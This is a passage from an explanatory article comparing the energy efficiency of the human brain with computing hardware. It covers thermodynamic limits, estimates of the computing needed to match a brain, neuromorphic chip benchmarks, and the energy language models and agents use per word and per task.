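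The table compares the four efficiency estimates. The operation counts for Levy and Calvert and for Ma and Guo follow from their published power and efficiency figures.

| Source | What counts as an operation | Power | Operations per second | Energy per operation, relative to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgiev and colleagues | A proton movement that releases the minimum heat | 3.7 W | 1.2 × 10^21 | 1 |
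| Ma and Guo | Erasing one bit of a floating-point number | 3 W | 8 × 10^20 | 1.3 |
| Levy and Calvert | One bit of mutual information | 0.1 W | 3 × 10^11 | 10^8 |
| Sandberg | One bit lost per spike | 20 W | 10^11 | 7 × 10^10 |

Georgiev and colleagues count 3.7 billion times as many operations as Levy and Calvert. Their power figure is 37 times as large, and the remaining factor of 10^8 comes from the choice of operation. Even the factor of 37 comes mostly from differences in what each group counts as computation, since both start from similar measurements of glucose use.

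### Limits on the computing needed to match a brain

Some forecasts about AI use the Landauer limit to bound how much computing a machine would need to do what a brain does. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, introduced a long study of this question for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. The study estimates the FLOP/s required in four ways. The one based on energy, which Carlsmith calls the limit method, works as follows:

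1. The brain uses at most 20 W. Some of that doesn't go to computing, but leaving it out wouldn't change the result by a factor of ten.
2. The brain's heat leaves through the blood and skull at about 310 K, so erasing a bit takes at least 3 × 10^-21 J.
3. The brain can therefore erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits per second.
4. If a useful step in the brain erases at least one bit on average, and one floating-point operation is enough to reproduce that step, then 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain.

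The limit is tighter for ordinary computer arithmetic. An operation that takes two 8-bit numbers and returns one 8-bit number erases at least 8 bits, so the brain's power allows at most 9 × 10^20 of these operations per second. Existing digital multiplier designs erase about 512 bits per 8-bit multiplication, which lowers the maximum to about 10^19 per second.

The fourth step doesn't follow from physics, because the brain's steps may not resemble floating-point operations. Carlsmith compares it to estimating the bricks needed for a new bridge from the mortar used in an old one, which works only if the old bridge was made of brick. In theory, a computer can also do any calculation without erasing bits, for example by saving one of the inputs when it multiplies, with manageable extra time and memory.

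Experts Carlsmith consulted still expected the brain to erase many bits. The physicist Jess Riedel pointed out that someone deciding which way to dodge a flying rock discards most of the information that trillions of photons bring to the eye. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, however, said brains might have relied on reversible mechanisms from the start if evolution had access to useful ones.

Carlsmith finds it more persuasive that the brain's known parts use far more energy than the Landauer limit. A cortical spike releases 10^10 to 10^11 kT, and Laughlin and colleagues had earlier estimated that synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 kT per bit. Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do the work of one floating-point operation. At a rough maximum of 2 × 10^20 ATP molecules per second, the brain could do the work of fewer than 2 × 10^19 operations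 per second. An ATP power of 8 to 11 W supplies only about 10^20 molecules per second, which would halve the bound. This argument is much better grounded in biology, but as Carlsmith acknowledges, it barely uses the Landauer limit.

Carlsmith considers it very unlikely that matching the brain takes more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, and gives less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10^21. This limit rules out little, because it is 70,000 times the top of Carlsmith's main range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, which comes from counting spikes and synapses. One very demanding approach uses a deep neural network to imitate a single cortical neuron in detail. Scaled up to 10^11 neurons, it needs about 10^21 FLOP/s, still below the limit. To match the brain, a machine would also need enough memory, fast enough access to it and the right software.

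Sandberg is more skeptical of using the brain's energy to predict what AI needs. He objects that anyone who assumes a number of operations and converts it to energy can get any answer they like. He was answering the physicist Lawrence Krauss, who wrote in 2015 that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts and that closing the gap with the brain would take about 120 years. At the 25 nanojoules per operation that Sandberg gives for computers of the time, 10 terawatts would power 4 × 10^20 operations per second, more than most estimates for the brain.

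He concludes that the brain's energy use proves only that a system with its abilities can run on that much power. An AI could use far more or far less, since it might work directly with high-level concepts instead of imitating billions of neurons. This is a good reason to read Carlsmith's bound as an amount of computing that is probably enough for AI, rather than the minimum it needs.

### Is the brain near practical limits?

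Cannell (2022), in *Brain Efficiency*, argues that the brain is about as efficient as a conventional learning machine of its size and power can be. This matters for how fast AI might improve. If hardware could become a million times more efficient than the brain, perhaps two decades of progress would remain after AI matched human abilities, and an AI that designs hardware might make that progress much faster. If the brain is already near the limit, most of the possible improvement will have happened before AI matches human abilities.

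Cannell's minimum is higher than Landauer's because it requires reliable switching. By Cannell's figures, a switch that uses 0.02 eV fails almost half the time, one that uses 0.1 eV fails 1% of the time, and one that uses 1 eV almost never fails. Switching a bit reliably therefore takes about 50 times as much energy as the Landauer limit.

Cannell treats a wire as a row of elements about a nanometer long, each of which uses this energy when a bit passes. Sending a bit takes about 100 fJ per millimeter, or about 10 fJ at lower voltage with error correction. At an average of 10 bits per second, the brain's axons and dendrites would need 0.1 to 1 W. These figures imply about a million kilometers of wiring, which is reasonable, since the neurons in Lennie's budget have about two million kilometers in gray matter alone.

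Cannell assumes that each synaptic event is a multiplication with 8-bit precision. An analog device needs about 100,000 charge carriers to keep random noise low enough for that precision. At 0.1 eV per carrier, all the brain's synapses together would need another 0.1 to 1 W. Cannell puts the brain's actual power at 10 W, 5 to 50 times the combined minimum.

The synaptic minimum depends heavily on the assumed precision. Each additional bit takes about four times as many carriers, so 5-bit synapses would need about a sixty-fourth of the energy. Cannell cites measurements of around 5 bits in the hippocampus, but argues that the most precise synapses account for most of the total. Cannell also says that the predicted 100,000 carriers match the number of ions that enter at a real synapse. The match is only rough, because Cannell's source, the 2001 rat budget, gives about 400,000 ions per vesicle.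 Synapses may also let in more ions than they need.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* challenges each of these steps. A device can use 1 eV to hold a bit reliably and recover most of that energy when it erases the bit, so only the Landauer minimum, kT ln 2, has to become heat. Cannell answered that conventional computers don't recover the energy, and that reaching the minimum would require unlimited time or an error rate too high to be useful. Both sides accept about 1 eV per bit for present technology, but they disagree about whether the laws of physics require that much.

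According to the reply, a machine also need not multiply in analog form. In principle, a digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers can take less than 0.32 eV, compared with about 6,000 eV for Cannell's analog version. Cannell objected that this ignores how engineers can actually build multipliers. Open Philanthropy quotes a count that supports him, of about 3,000 transistors in an 8-bit digital multiplier. At 1 eV per transistor, the digital version would still use half as much energy as the analog one, before counting its wires.

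The objection about wires is the most damaging. Erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, but moving one doesn't. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and whoever stops it can recover the energy that set it moving. Light and superconductors can also carry signals with very little loss. A commenter on Cannell's essay gave ordinary cable as a practical counterexample. Equipment for 10-gigabit Ethernet sends 10 billion bits per second in each direction over 100 meters of copper, using 2 to 5 W at each end. That is 2 to 5 fJ per bit per millimeter, below even Cannell's lower figure.

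Cannell answers that such methods don't suit the short, dense wiring inside a chip or a brain. Light's wavelength is about a thousand times too long, and he considers superconductors impractical for the foreseeable future. He agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation" when he means computers that don't recover their energy. With that qualification, the comparison with axons is fairly good. In the revised rat budget, a spike uses roughly 240 fJ per millimeter of axon, a few times Cannell's figure for one reliable bit. But that minimum applies to one kind of wire, and a better kind would lower it.

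Shorter wires would save energy too. Cannell argues that heat prevents this, because a brain a tenth as wide with the same power would reach about 1,180 K if it lost heat by radiation. Commenters replied that blood cools the brain, and that chips also lose heat mainly to whatever they touch. Cannell responded that a coolant can carry only a limited amount of heat through a given surface. That is true, but it doesn't justify using the radiation formula.

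The dispute continued when Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel offered money for checking the essay's technical claims, in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*. *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* rejects the claim that losses in chip wiring are close to their minimum, but adds that the question doesn't directly matter for the risks of AI. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* makes the broader criticism that Cannell's comparison of efficiency requires measuring how much computation a brain "performs." Carlsmith doesn't need that measurement, because he asks how much computing it would take to model the brain's mechanisms.

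Cannell makes a plausible case that conventional parts, wired like the brain and doing the same number of synaptic operations, couldn't use a million times less energy than the brain. The case for a limit on AI is much weaker, because a different algorithm might need fewer operations or shorter connections, and a machine can also use more than 10 W.

### If the brain's power were wrong by a factor of two

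The table below shows how halving the power would change these results. For Georgiev and colleagues, it halves the cortex's total power but keeps their figures for resting potentials and glia. For the others, it halves the power and keeps the number of operations, or the minimum power, the same.

| Result | As stated | At half the power |
|---|---|---|
| Most bits a 16 W brain could erase per second | 5.4 × 10^21 | 2.7 × 10^21 |
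| Operations per second, Georgiev and colleagues | 1.2 × 10^21 | 4.9 × 10^20 |
| Efficiency, Ma and Guo | 79% | 158% |
| Energy per bit relative to the limit, Levy and Calvert | 10^8 | 5 × 10^7 |
| Energy per bit relative to the limit, Sandberg | 7 × 10^10 | 3 × 10^10 |
| Upper bound on FLOP/s, Carlsmith | 7 × 10^21 | 3 × 10^21 |
| Brain's power relative to the practical minimum, Cannell | 5–50 times | 2.5–25 times |

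Only Ma and Guo's conclusion would fail, because it would imply an efficiency above 100%, which is impossible. Georgiev and colleagues' estimate of the number of operations would fall by more than half, but they would still place the cortex exactly at the limit, since their method gives that answer at any power. Carlsmith's bound would still be more than 30,000 times the top of his main range. Doubling the power instead would put the brain 10 to 100 times above Cannell's minimum, which would weaken the claim that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the limit.

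## Comparisons with chips, operation by operation

According to a popular comparison, the brain performs an exaflop (10^18 floating-point operations per second) on 20 W, while a supercomputer needs about 20 MW to do the same. That would make the brain a million times as efficient. Advait Madhavan, a researcher at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), made the comparison in NIST's *Brain-Inspired Computing Can Help Us Create Faster, More Energy-Efficient Devices*, and IFLScience's *The Human Brain Runs On 20 Watts Of Power* later repeated it.

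The supercomputer is Frontier, at Oak Ridge, which has demonstrated an exaflop. Nobody has measured how many operations per second the brain performs. When a reader asked where the brain's figure came from, Madhavan pointed to an appendix in a 2008 roadmap for brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a brain on a computer) from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Madhavan summarized its estimates as 10^15 to 10^18 operations per second and called them back-of-the-envelope calculations. The blog post uses the top of that range, which is an exaflop.

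The appendix itself lists estimates from about 10^12 to 10^28. Two of them come out at roughly an exaflop:

- The first multiplies 10^11 neurons by up to 10,000 synapses each and up to 1,000 signals per second. The brain's average firing rate is probably nearer one spike per second.
- The second divides each of 10^11 neurons into 10,000 compartments and allows 1,200 floating-point operations per second for the electrical equations of each compartment. This is the work a computer would do to simulate the brain in detail. Simulating a splash of water takes a lot of arithmetic too, but the water doesn't do any.

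Frontier manages 5 × 10^10 operations per joule. The table compares the brain with it, using different counts of the brain's operations.

| Brain's operations per second | Where the count comes from | Brain's advantage at 20 W | Brain's advantage at 15 W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^12 | Scaling up from the retina, low end | 1 | 1.3 |
| 2 × 10^14 | One operation per synaptic event | 200 | 270 |
| 10^17 | 5,000 synapses per neuron, 100 signals per second | 100,000 | 130,000 |
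| 10^18 | Madhavan's exaflop | 1 million | 1.3 million |
| 10^28 | Switching of protein tubes inside cells | 10^16 | 1.3 × 10^16 |

The claim depends mostly on how many operations the brain is assumed to perform. Choosing a different count can change the ratio a millionfold, even without the last row, while correcting the brain's power from 20 W to 15 W changes it by only a third.

### Synaptic operations per joule

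Counting synaptic events is more defensible because the brain does perform them. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that it performs 3.5 to 35 trillion per joule, and compares this with 170 AI accelerators (chips for neural-network arithmetic) from the Lincoln AI Computing Survey. Most of the chips perform fewer than 3.5 trillion operations per joule, but some that work with 4-bit or 8-bit integers approach or exceed that figure. If the trend in chip efficiency continues, a digital multiplication could take as little energy as a synaptic event within the next decade.

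A multiply-accumulate counts as two operations in chip ratings, so a chip rated at 3.5 trillion operations per joule performs 1.75 trillion multiply-accumulates per joule. If a synaptic event corresponds to one multiply-accumulate, a chip needs a rating of 7 trillion operations per joule to match the lower estimate for the brain.

Some neuromorphic (brain-inspired) hardware can also run ordinary neural networks, so its efficiency can be rated in the same units. *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 2.7 trillion 8-bit operations per joule. The Next Platform's *Sandia Pushes The Neuromorphic AI Envelope With Hala Point Supercomputer* (2024) gives 15 trillion operations per joule for Hala Point, a Sandia National Laboratories machine that uses Intel's Loihi 2 chips. But it also gives the machine's speed as 20 quadrillion operations per second and its power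 as 2,600 W, which works out to 7.7 trillion per joule. The higher figure may not cover the whole machine, or it may apply to a different workload.

The next table converts these ratings into energy per multiply-accumulate and compares them with both ends of the range the evidence supports for the brain, 20 to 230 fJ per synaptic event.

| Hardware rating | Energy per multiply-accumulate | If a synaptic event takes 20 fJ | If a synaptic event takes 230 fJ |
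|---|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker2, 2.7 trillion per joule | 740 fJ | Brain uses 37 times less | Brain uses 3 times less |
| Hala Point, 7.7 trillion | 260 fJ | Brain uses 13 times less | About equal |
| Hala Point, 15 trillion | 133 fJ | Brain uses 7 times less | Brain uses 1.7 times more |

Whether the brain is more efficient than the most efficient hardware here depends on which estimate of the brain's energy use we accept. At 1 fJ per event, the brain is more than a hundred times as efficient as any chip in the table, but at 1,250 fJ, which follows from Lennie's very low firing rate, it is less efficient than all of them.

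### Why SpiNNaker has several figures

Ratings for ordinary arithmetic don't show how much energy a machine needs to imitate spiking neurons. Researchers have measured that directly on SpiNNaker, the predecessor of SpiNNaker2. It consists of many small, low-power processors that simulate neurons in software and send each other spikes as short messages. van Albada, Rowley and colleagues (2018), in *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker*, measured its energy use on a model of cortex and collected earlier results:

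| Hardware | Network | What the energy covers | Energy per synaptic event |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 48-chip board | Up to 250,000 neurons | Increase above baseline | 8 nJ |
| One 48-chip board | Up to 250,000 neurons | Whole board | 20 nJ |
| One 4-chip board | 10,000 neurons | Synaptic events alone | 43 nJ |
| One 4-chip board | 10,000 neurons | Whole board | 110 nJ |
| Six 48-chip boards | Cortical model, 77,169 neurons | Running the simulation | 5,900 nJ |

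The 8 nJ and 20 nJ figures come from the same experiment. The 8 nJ figure leaves out the power the board draws before it processes any spikes. That baseline is 60% of the board's energy use, while the fixed part of the brain's energy use is 20% to 40% of its total.

The jump to 5,900 nJ comes mostly from the network. The cortical model represents the tissue under one square millimeter of cortex, with about 300 million synapses. It needs time steps of 0.1 milliseconds, while SpiNNaker's designers had planned for 1 millisecond. They had also assumed about 1,000 incoming synapses per neuron, but the model has closer to 10,000.

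Each processor has 200,000 clock cycles per millisecond, just enough for the network it was designed to run. This simulation had ten times as many neuron updates and ten times as many synapses, which raised the requirement to 2 million cycles. It should therefore have run ten times slower than real time, but other overheads made it 20 times slower. The software also had to limit each processor to only 80 neurons, so more than half of the processors were unused.

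The boards drew 277 W throughout. van Albada and colleagues calculated that with better software, half a board drawing 30 W should be able to run the model in real time. Two factors then explain the result:

1. Running 20 times slower than real time multiplies the energy by 20.
2. Drawing 277 W instead of 30 W multiplies it by about 9.
3. Dividing 5,900 nJ by both gives about 32 nJ, close to the whole-board figure for the easier network.

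So nearly all of the 300-fold increase over 20 nJ is energy for keeping the hardware running while it processes few events per second.

The same team ran the model on a conventional computer cluster with NEST, a program for simulating spiking networks. The cluster used 5,800 nJ per synaptic event, almost the same as SpiNNaker. This figure depends on which equipment is counted. It includes the switch that connects the computers, which adds 226 W however many are running, so three computers were more efficient than two. Without the switch, two computers were most efficient, at 4,400 nJ per event.

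### Newer machines on the same model

The cortical model has become a standard test. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) compares results from many machines by the energy drawn at the wall socket per synaptic event. The comparison excludes the energy used to build the network in memory before the simulation starts.

| System | Year | Speed | Energy per synaptic event |
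|---|---|---|---|
| NEST on 12 cluster computers | 2018 | 2.5 times slower than real time | 9,900 nJ |
| SpiNNaker, improved software | 2019 | Real time | 600 nJ |
| NEST on one server | 2022 | 1.5 times faster | 330 nJ |
| GeNN software on one graphics card | 2023 | 3.7 times faster | 74 nJ |
| neuroAIx, 35 reprogrammable chips | 2023 | 20 times faster | 48 nJ |

SpiNNaker's energy per event fell tenfold between 2018 and 2019 on the same chips, because programmers found a better way to divide up the work. (Senk and colleagues list its 2018 result as 4,400 nJ, but the original paper gives that figure for NEST without the switch.) An ordinary graphics card has since overtaken it, but this isn't a fair test of the two designs because the card was made with a 5-nanometer process and SpiNNaker dates from the era of 130 nanometers.

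BrainScaleS-1's circuits physically reproduce the voltages of neurons instead of calculating them, and run about 10,000 times faster than biological neurons. Schmidt, Grübl and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware*, report less than 12 nJ per synaptic event. They divided an assumed maximum power of 2 kW by 162 billion events per second, and expect the true power to be much lower. The machine could only hold a reduced version of the model, with 2.4 million synapses instead of 300 million.

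The 12 nJ figure also excludes the energy used while setting up a run and reading out the results. The circuits simulate 10 seconds of brain activity in a millisecond, but the whole procedure takes about 10 seconds. If the machine drew 2 kW all that time, each event would use about 120,000 nJ. The 12 nJ figure is realistic for long experiments, such as the team's simulation of more than a year of activity in 53 minutes.

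Senk and colleagues write that hardware using about 10 nJ per event consumes "five to six orders" of magnitude more energy than the brain, citing a range of 19 to 760 fJ for the cortex. At 19 fJ, which assumes 4 spikes per second, the hardware uses 530,000 times as much energy. At 760 fJ, which assumes 0.1 spikes per second, it uses 13,000 times as much, only about four orders of magnitude.

Senk and colleagues expect SpiNNaker2 to use about a tenth as much energy as its predecessor. That would be roughly 2 nJ per synaptic event for an easy network. The chip's designers report more than 1.8 billion synaptic events per second with 1-millisecond time steps, and a baseline power below 250 mW. At that rate, the baseline would add at most 0.14 nJ per event.

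The same chip can perform 4.5 trillion 8-bit operations per second, 2,500 times the number of synaptic events it can process. Matrix arithmetic is regular, so each core can feed a block of 64 multiply-accumulate units with a steady stream of numbers, but spikes arrive irregularly and the core has to look up which synapses each one affects. Hala Point has a smaller gap. It handles 380 trillion synaptic operations per second at 2,600 W, or 6.8 pJ each, about 50 times the energy per operation implied by its 8-bit rating.

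Much lower figures for neuromorphic chips usually cover only the activity of individual circuits. Toomey and colleagues list 25 pJ for IBM's TrueNorth and 100 pJ for Neurogrid. *SpikeBill* (2026), a program for estimating the energy use of spiking networks, uses an estimate of 23 pJ per synaptic event, with a range of 12 to 36 pJ. This estimate is scaled down from a model of Intel's first Loihi chip. The program adds energy for other work separately, including 33 pJ each time the chip updates a neuron and another 14 pJ if the neuron is active.

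This extra energy use matters most in sparsely connected networks. Suppose an active neuron fires once per second and the chip updates it every millisecond. The updates take 47 nJ per second. If the neuron has 8,000 output synapses, the synaptic events take another 185 nJ per second, and the average including updates is 29 pJ per event. With only 100 output synapses, the events take 2.3 nJ per second, and the average rises to about 500 pJ.

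Power that doesn't depend on spikes can matter even more. *Full Feature Spiking Neural Network Simulation on Micro-Controllers for Neuromorphic Applications* (2026) gives Loihi's energy as 23.6 pJ per spike, plus about 1 W of system overhead. At a billion spikes per second, the overhead adds about 1,000 pJ to each spike. A system can also draw little power and still use a lot of energy per spike. The paper's own system runs a network of 186 neurons on 30 mW, far less power than the brain uses, but at about 1,000 spikes per second it uses 30 microjoules per spike.

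### Memory, cooling and peak rates

The energy of one operation on a conventional chip depends mainly on how far the numbers have to travel. With the figures from *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, 20 fJ for an addition and 1.3 nJ (1.3 million fJ) for a fetch, the energy per addition falls as the chip reuses the numbers it has fetched:

energy per addition = 20 fJ + 1,300,000 fJ ÷ number of uses

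If data is used 1,000 times per fetch, an addition takes 1,320 fJ. Matching the 80 fJ of a synaptic event would need about 22,000 uses per fetch. AI systems achieve a lot of reuse by processing many requests together. The brain doesn't need this reuse because a synapse stores its strength where it acts on a signal.

Keeping all the numbers close to the arithmetic is hard because each chip holds so little memory. The largest accelerator in Olin-Ammentorp's survey stores 288 GB. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that a synapse stores 4.7 bits, so the brain's 1.5 to 3.3 × 10^14 synapses would hold about 90 to 190 TB. Storing that much would take 300 to 700 of these accelerators. At 500 W each, they would draw 150 to 350 kW, however efficient their arithmetic was.

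Cooling can greatly change a comparison. Toomey and colleagues calculate that one synapse in their proposed superconducting circuit would release 0.005 fJ per spike, 2,000 times less than their figure of 10 fJ for the brain. But superconductors work only at very low temperatures, and removing each joule of heat takes about 400 joules of electricity. Including cooling raises the circuit's energy use to about 2 fJ per spike, only five times less than the brain's. Ordinary computers need cooling too, but van Albada and colleagues did not count the energy used to cool the room.

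Published ratings also tend to be peaks. SpiNNaker2 reaches 4.5 trillion operations per second in its high-performance mode and 2.7 trillion operations per joule in its high-efficiency mode, so dividing one by the other doesn't give the chip's power draw in either mode. Hala Point's 20 quadrillion is an "equivalent" rate for sparse neural networks, in which many of the numbers are zero, and it probably counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips. The brain's figure is an average over everything it does, so the fairest comparison is with a chip's performance on real work, including time spent waiting.

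### Whether a synaptic event is one operation

All of these ratios count a synaptic event as about one multiply-accumulate, but there are good reasons to think it does less. In an artificial network, the chip multiplies each input by the strength, or weight, of the connection. A spike is either there or not, so a machine only has to add the weight, as Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2025) note in *Temporal-adaptive Weight Quantization for Spiking Neural Networks*. Their own spiking network restricts each weight to +1, 0 or −1 at any moment, which reduced its accuracy by only 0.22% on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition.

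Many spikes that reach a synapse also release no transmitter, so they have no effect on the next neuron. These failures might provide useful randomness, but it's hard to see why each should count as a full multiplication.

A synapse's response depends on how recently it was last active, and its effect on the receiving neuron fades over milliseconds. The result of a multiply-accumulate depends only on its current inputs. Synapses can also change their strength as they work, whereas the weights of a finished AI model stay fixed while a chip runs it. Reproducing all of this could take many operations per synaptic event.

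Dendrites might add further computation, because a branch can respond more strongly to inputs together than the sum of its responses to each one alone. *Dendritic nonlinearities* tested whether this makes a network more capable. The team replaced the artificial neurons in an image-recognition network with ones that had 4, 16 or 64 branches, and used fewer of them to keep the number of weights the same. The new networks performed about as well as the original, as long as they kept at least a quarter of its neurons. Branches mainly reduced how much information the neurons had to send each other. This is evidence against counting extra operations per synapse for dendrites, though the artificial branches were far simpler than real ones.

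The comparison also depends on whether to count synapses that receive no spike. A conventional chip usually multiplies every weight by its input at every step, even if the input is zero. The absence of a spike also gives a neuron information, but this isn't counted as a synaptic event. If the brain's 2 × 10^14 synapses worked in steps of 10 milliseconds, a chip that did the same job without skipping zeros would perform 2 × 10^16 multiply-accumulates per second, 100 times the number of synaptic events. Several of the higher estimates in the Oxford roadmap assume around 100 signals per second at each synapse, which has the same effect. Counting silent synapses is reasonable only if the chip's rating also includes multiplications by zero, as Hala Point's seems to.

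Carlsmith's main range for the computing needed to match the brain is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. At 2 × 10^14 synaptic events per second, that is 0.05 to 500 floating-point operations per event. The comparisons above assume one multiply-accumulate, or two operations, which is reasonable but uncertain. At 500 operations per event, the brain's advantage in every comparison would be 250 times larger. At 0.05, it would be 40 times smaller, and SpiNNaker2's arithmetic would use less energy than the brain even if the brain used only 20 fJ per event.

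### One comparison with different boundaries

This comparison assumes that a synaptic event does the same work as one addition. For the brain, the wide boundary includes the whole organ's energy use, with the earlier central value of 80 fJ per event. The narrow boundary includes only the 0.1 W that Levy and Calvert assign to computation in the cortex, which is 0.7 fJ per event when divided among 1.4 × 10^14 synapses at 1 spike per second. The table shows how many times as much energy the machine uses as the brain.

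| What the machine's energy covers | Energy | Compared with the whole brain (80 fJ) | Compared with cortical computation (0.7 fJ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One addition | 20 fJ | 0.25 | 28 |
| One addition, with 1,000 uses per fetch | 1,320 fJ | 17 | 1,900 |
| One addition and its own fetch | 1.3 nJ | 16,000 | 1.8 million |
| One synaptic event on a whole SpiNNaker board | 20 nJ | 250,000 | 28 million |

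The top-left and bottom-right comparisons are mismatched, although their arithmetic is correct. The first compares a bare addition with the whole brain, which makes the machine look four times as efficient as the brain. The machine looks 28 million times less efficient in the second, which compares a whole circuit board with only the brain's synaptic currents.

Matching the boundaries narrows the range but still leaves two answers. SpiNNaker uses 28 times as much energy for the arithmetic alone, and 250,000 times as much for the whole system. The second figure is more useful to someone who wants to run a large spiking network, because they must also power the memory and idle processors. But it applies only to SpiNNaker and doesn't establish the limits of silicon.

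The choice between average and marginal energy matters less here. If an extra synaptic event in the brain takes 60% to 80% of the average 80 fJ, SpiNNaker's marginal energy of 8 nJ per event is 125,000 to 170,000 times the brain's. Comparing SpiNNaker's marginal energy with the brain's average lowers the ratio to 100,000, while comparing SpiNNaker's average with the brain's marginal energy raises it to as much as 420,000.

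A comparison that includes a data center's cooling and power supply should arguably include the heart, lungs and digestive system too. A resting body uses about 87 W, and counting all of it would raise the energy per synaptic event from 80 to about 440 fJ.

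## Comparisons by task and by lifetime

Comparing brains and computers operation by operation requires knowing how many chip operations are equivalent to one synaptic event, and nobody knows that number. Some authors therefore compare the energy used to produce finished work, such as a word, an answer or a report. Olin-Ammentorp points out that language models have made this possible, since people and machines can now do many of the same tasks. Comparing power alone also ignores how much work gets done. An H100 graphics chip draws hundreds of watts, but it can write for a dozen or more people at once.

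### Energy per word

People in conversation speak about 200 words per minute, so a 20 W brain uses 20 × 60 ÷ 200 = 6 J per word. Olin-Ammentorp's comparison uses measurements of the energy per token for 12 language models on NVIDIA H100 and B200 chips. A token is the word or piece of a word that a model handles as one unit, and Olin-Ammentorp assumed two tokens per word. On that assumption, the models used clearly less energy per word than the brain.

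The 6 J figure attributes all of the brain's energy use to speech. Olin-Ammentorp defends this by arguing that the brain can't switch off its other work, such as seeing and regulating the body. The table shows the results under other assumptions. The 1 W row counts only the 5% that concentration adds to the brain's energy use. The writing column uses 300 words per hour, the rate that Tomlinson, Black and colleagues (2024) assumed for human writers in *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI than for humans*.

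| Human power counted | Speaking, 200 words per minute | Writing, 300 words per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Extra power of concentration, 1 W | 0.3 J per word | 12 J per word |
| Whole brain, 20 W | 6 J | 240 J |
| Whole body, 100 W | 30 J | 1,200 J |

Only the 0.3 J figure makes the brain more efficient than the machine, at least for large models. It equals 0.15 J per token, while *Position* (2026) lists 1.1 to 3.5 J per token for models of about 65 billion parameters on an H100. Counting the whole body, or writing instead of speech, increases the machine's advantage. Even the 12 J of extra energy per written word is more than the 2 to 7 J those models would use. But an hour of writing includes planning and revising, so a fair figure for the machine has to include its preparation too.

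### Batching, reasoning and cooling

When a chip works on several requests at once, they share the energy of fetching the model's weights from memory. Olin-Ammentorp describes the effect with a simple formula:

energy per token = (m × b + k) ÷ b

Here b is the batch size (the number of requests the chip handles together), k is the energy of the shared work, and m is the energy that each request adds. A request processed alone accounts for all of k. In a large batch, each request's share of k is small and the energy per token approaches m, though each user waits longer for the next word.

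The figure of 3.5 J per token in *Position* applies to a batch of eight and comes to 7 J per word, slightly more than a speaking brain uses. Storing the weights as 4-bit numbers lowers it to 1.2 J per token. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, measured the chip energy of 86 models and warn that a chip serving one request at a time can use much more energy per token than one with full batches. Without batching, the model in *Position* would therefore use more than 7 J per word, which would widen the gap with the speaking brain. This matters to someone who runs a model alone on their own hardware, but much less to the customers of a busy service.

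Many models also write a long chain of reasoning, which users may never see, before they answer. Yang and Armour tested 44 configurations with this reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average and raised the median score by 4.5 points, though eight configurations scored lower. When they let four models write at greater length, tokens near the end took 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy as those near the start.

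Yang and Armour's measurements, like those Olin-Ammentorp used, cover only the graphics chips. According to *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026), these chips account for 50% to 70% of a data center's power. Including the other processors, the cooling and the power supply therefore multiplies the energy by 1.4 to 2.

In *TokWatt*, Bahi (2026) collected 134 published energy estimates and adjusted them to include the whole server and its cooling. A short chat answer takes about 0.34 Wh, or 1,200 J, and has 250 to 500 visible tokens. The energy per word is therefore 5 to 10 J, about what a brain uses per word when speaking. It isn't clear that Olin-Ammentorp's ranking still holds when the whole server and its cooling are counted.

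An answer from a reasoning model takes 4.7 Wh in Bahi's database, with a range from 1.1 to 34 Wh. If the answer is 500 words long, that is 34 J per word, slightly more than a person's whole body uses per word while speaking. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) cites an estimate near the top of the range, 33.8 Wh for GPT-5 with a high reasoning setting, 10,000 tokens of input and 1,500 of output. That is about 160 J per word, still less than the 240 J per word that a person's brain uses while they write 300 words per hour.

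### From queries to finished tasks

A typical query is a poor guide to total energy use because queries differ so much. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (Garland and Heneghan, 2026) modeled AI use at Australian universities. The most energy-intensive 10% of requests accounted for about 60% of the total energy. Multiplying a typical figure by the number of prompts people type would understate the total by a factor of about 3.4, partly because one prompt can trigger several hidden calls to the model. These results depend on an assumed mix of tasks, since providers publish little about how people use their services.

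Energy per word is almost meaningless for agents, which carry out a task in many steps. The median request from GitHub's Copilot coding agent reads 68,000 tokens and writes 247, according to data in *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026). The chip reuses saved work for about 93% of the input, so it computes only around 5,000 tokens afresh. Reading the saved work still takes energy, and *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) found that such reads make up 94.8% of the tokens in coding agents' work. When an agent delegates part of a job to other agents, the main log also undercounts their tokens tenfold.

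Bahi estimates that one task delegated to a coding agent uses 150 Wh, with a range of 60 to 290 Wh. That energy would power a 20 W brain for seven and a half hours, while the energy used for a short chat answer would power it for one minute. The agent estimate is weak evidence because it relies on one user's logs and an assumed energy per token.

Better evidence comes from *Joules-to-GDP*, by Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026). They ran AI agents on 220 professional tasks from 44 occupations and measured the energy used by the graphics chips, processors and memory until the work was finished. Human experts had done the same tasks in a median of 2.34 hours. Another AI model compared the two results with their sources hidden. If the agent's result was at least as good as the expert's, Zeinali and colleagues credited the agent with the expert's time minus its running time. If it was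 worse, they credited the agent with no time but still counted the energy it used.

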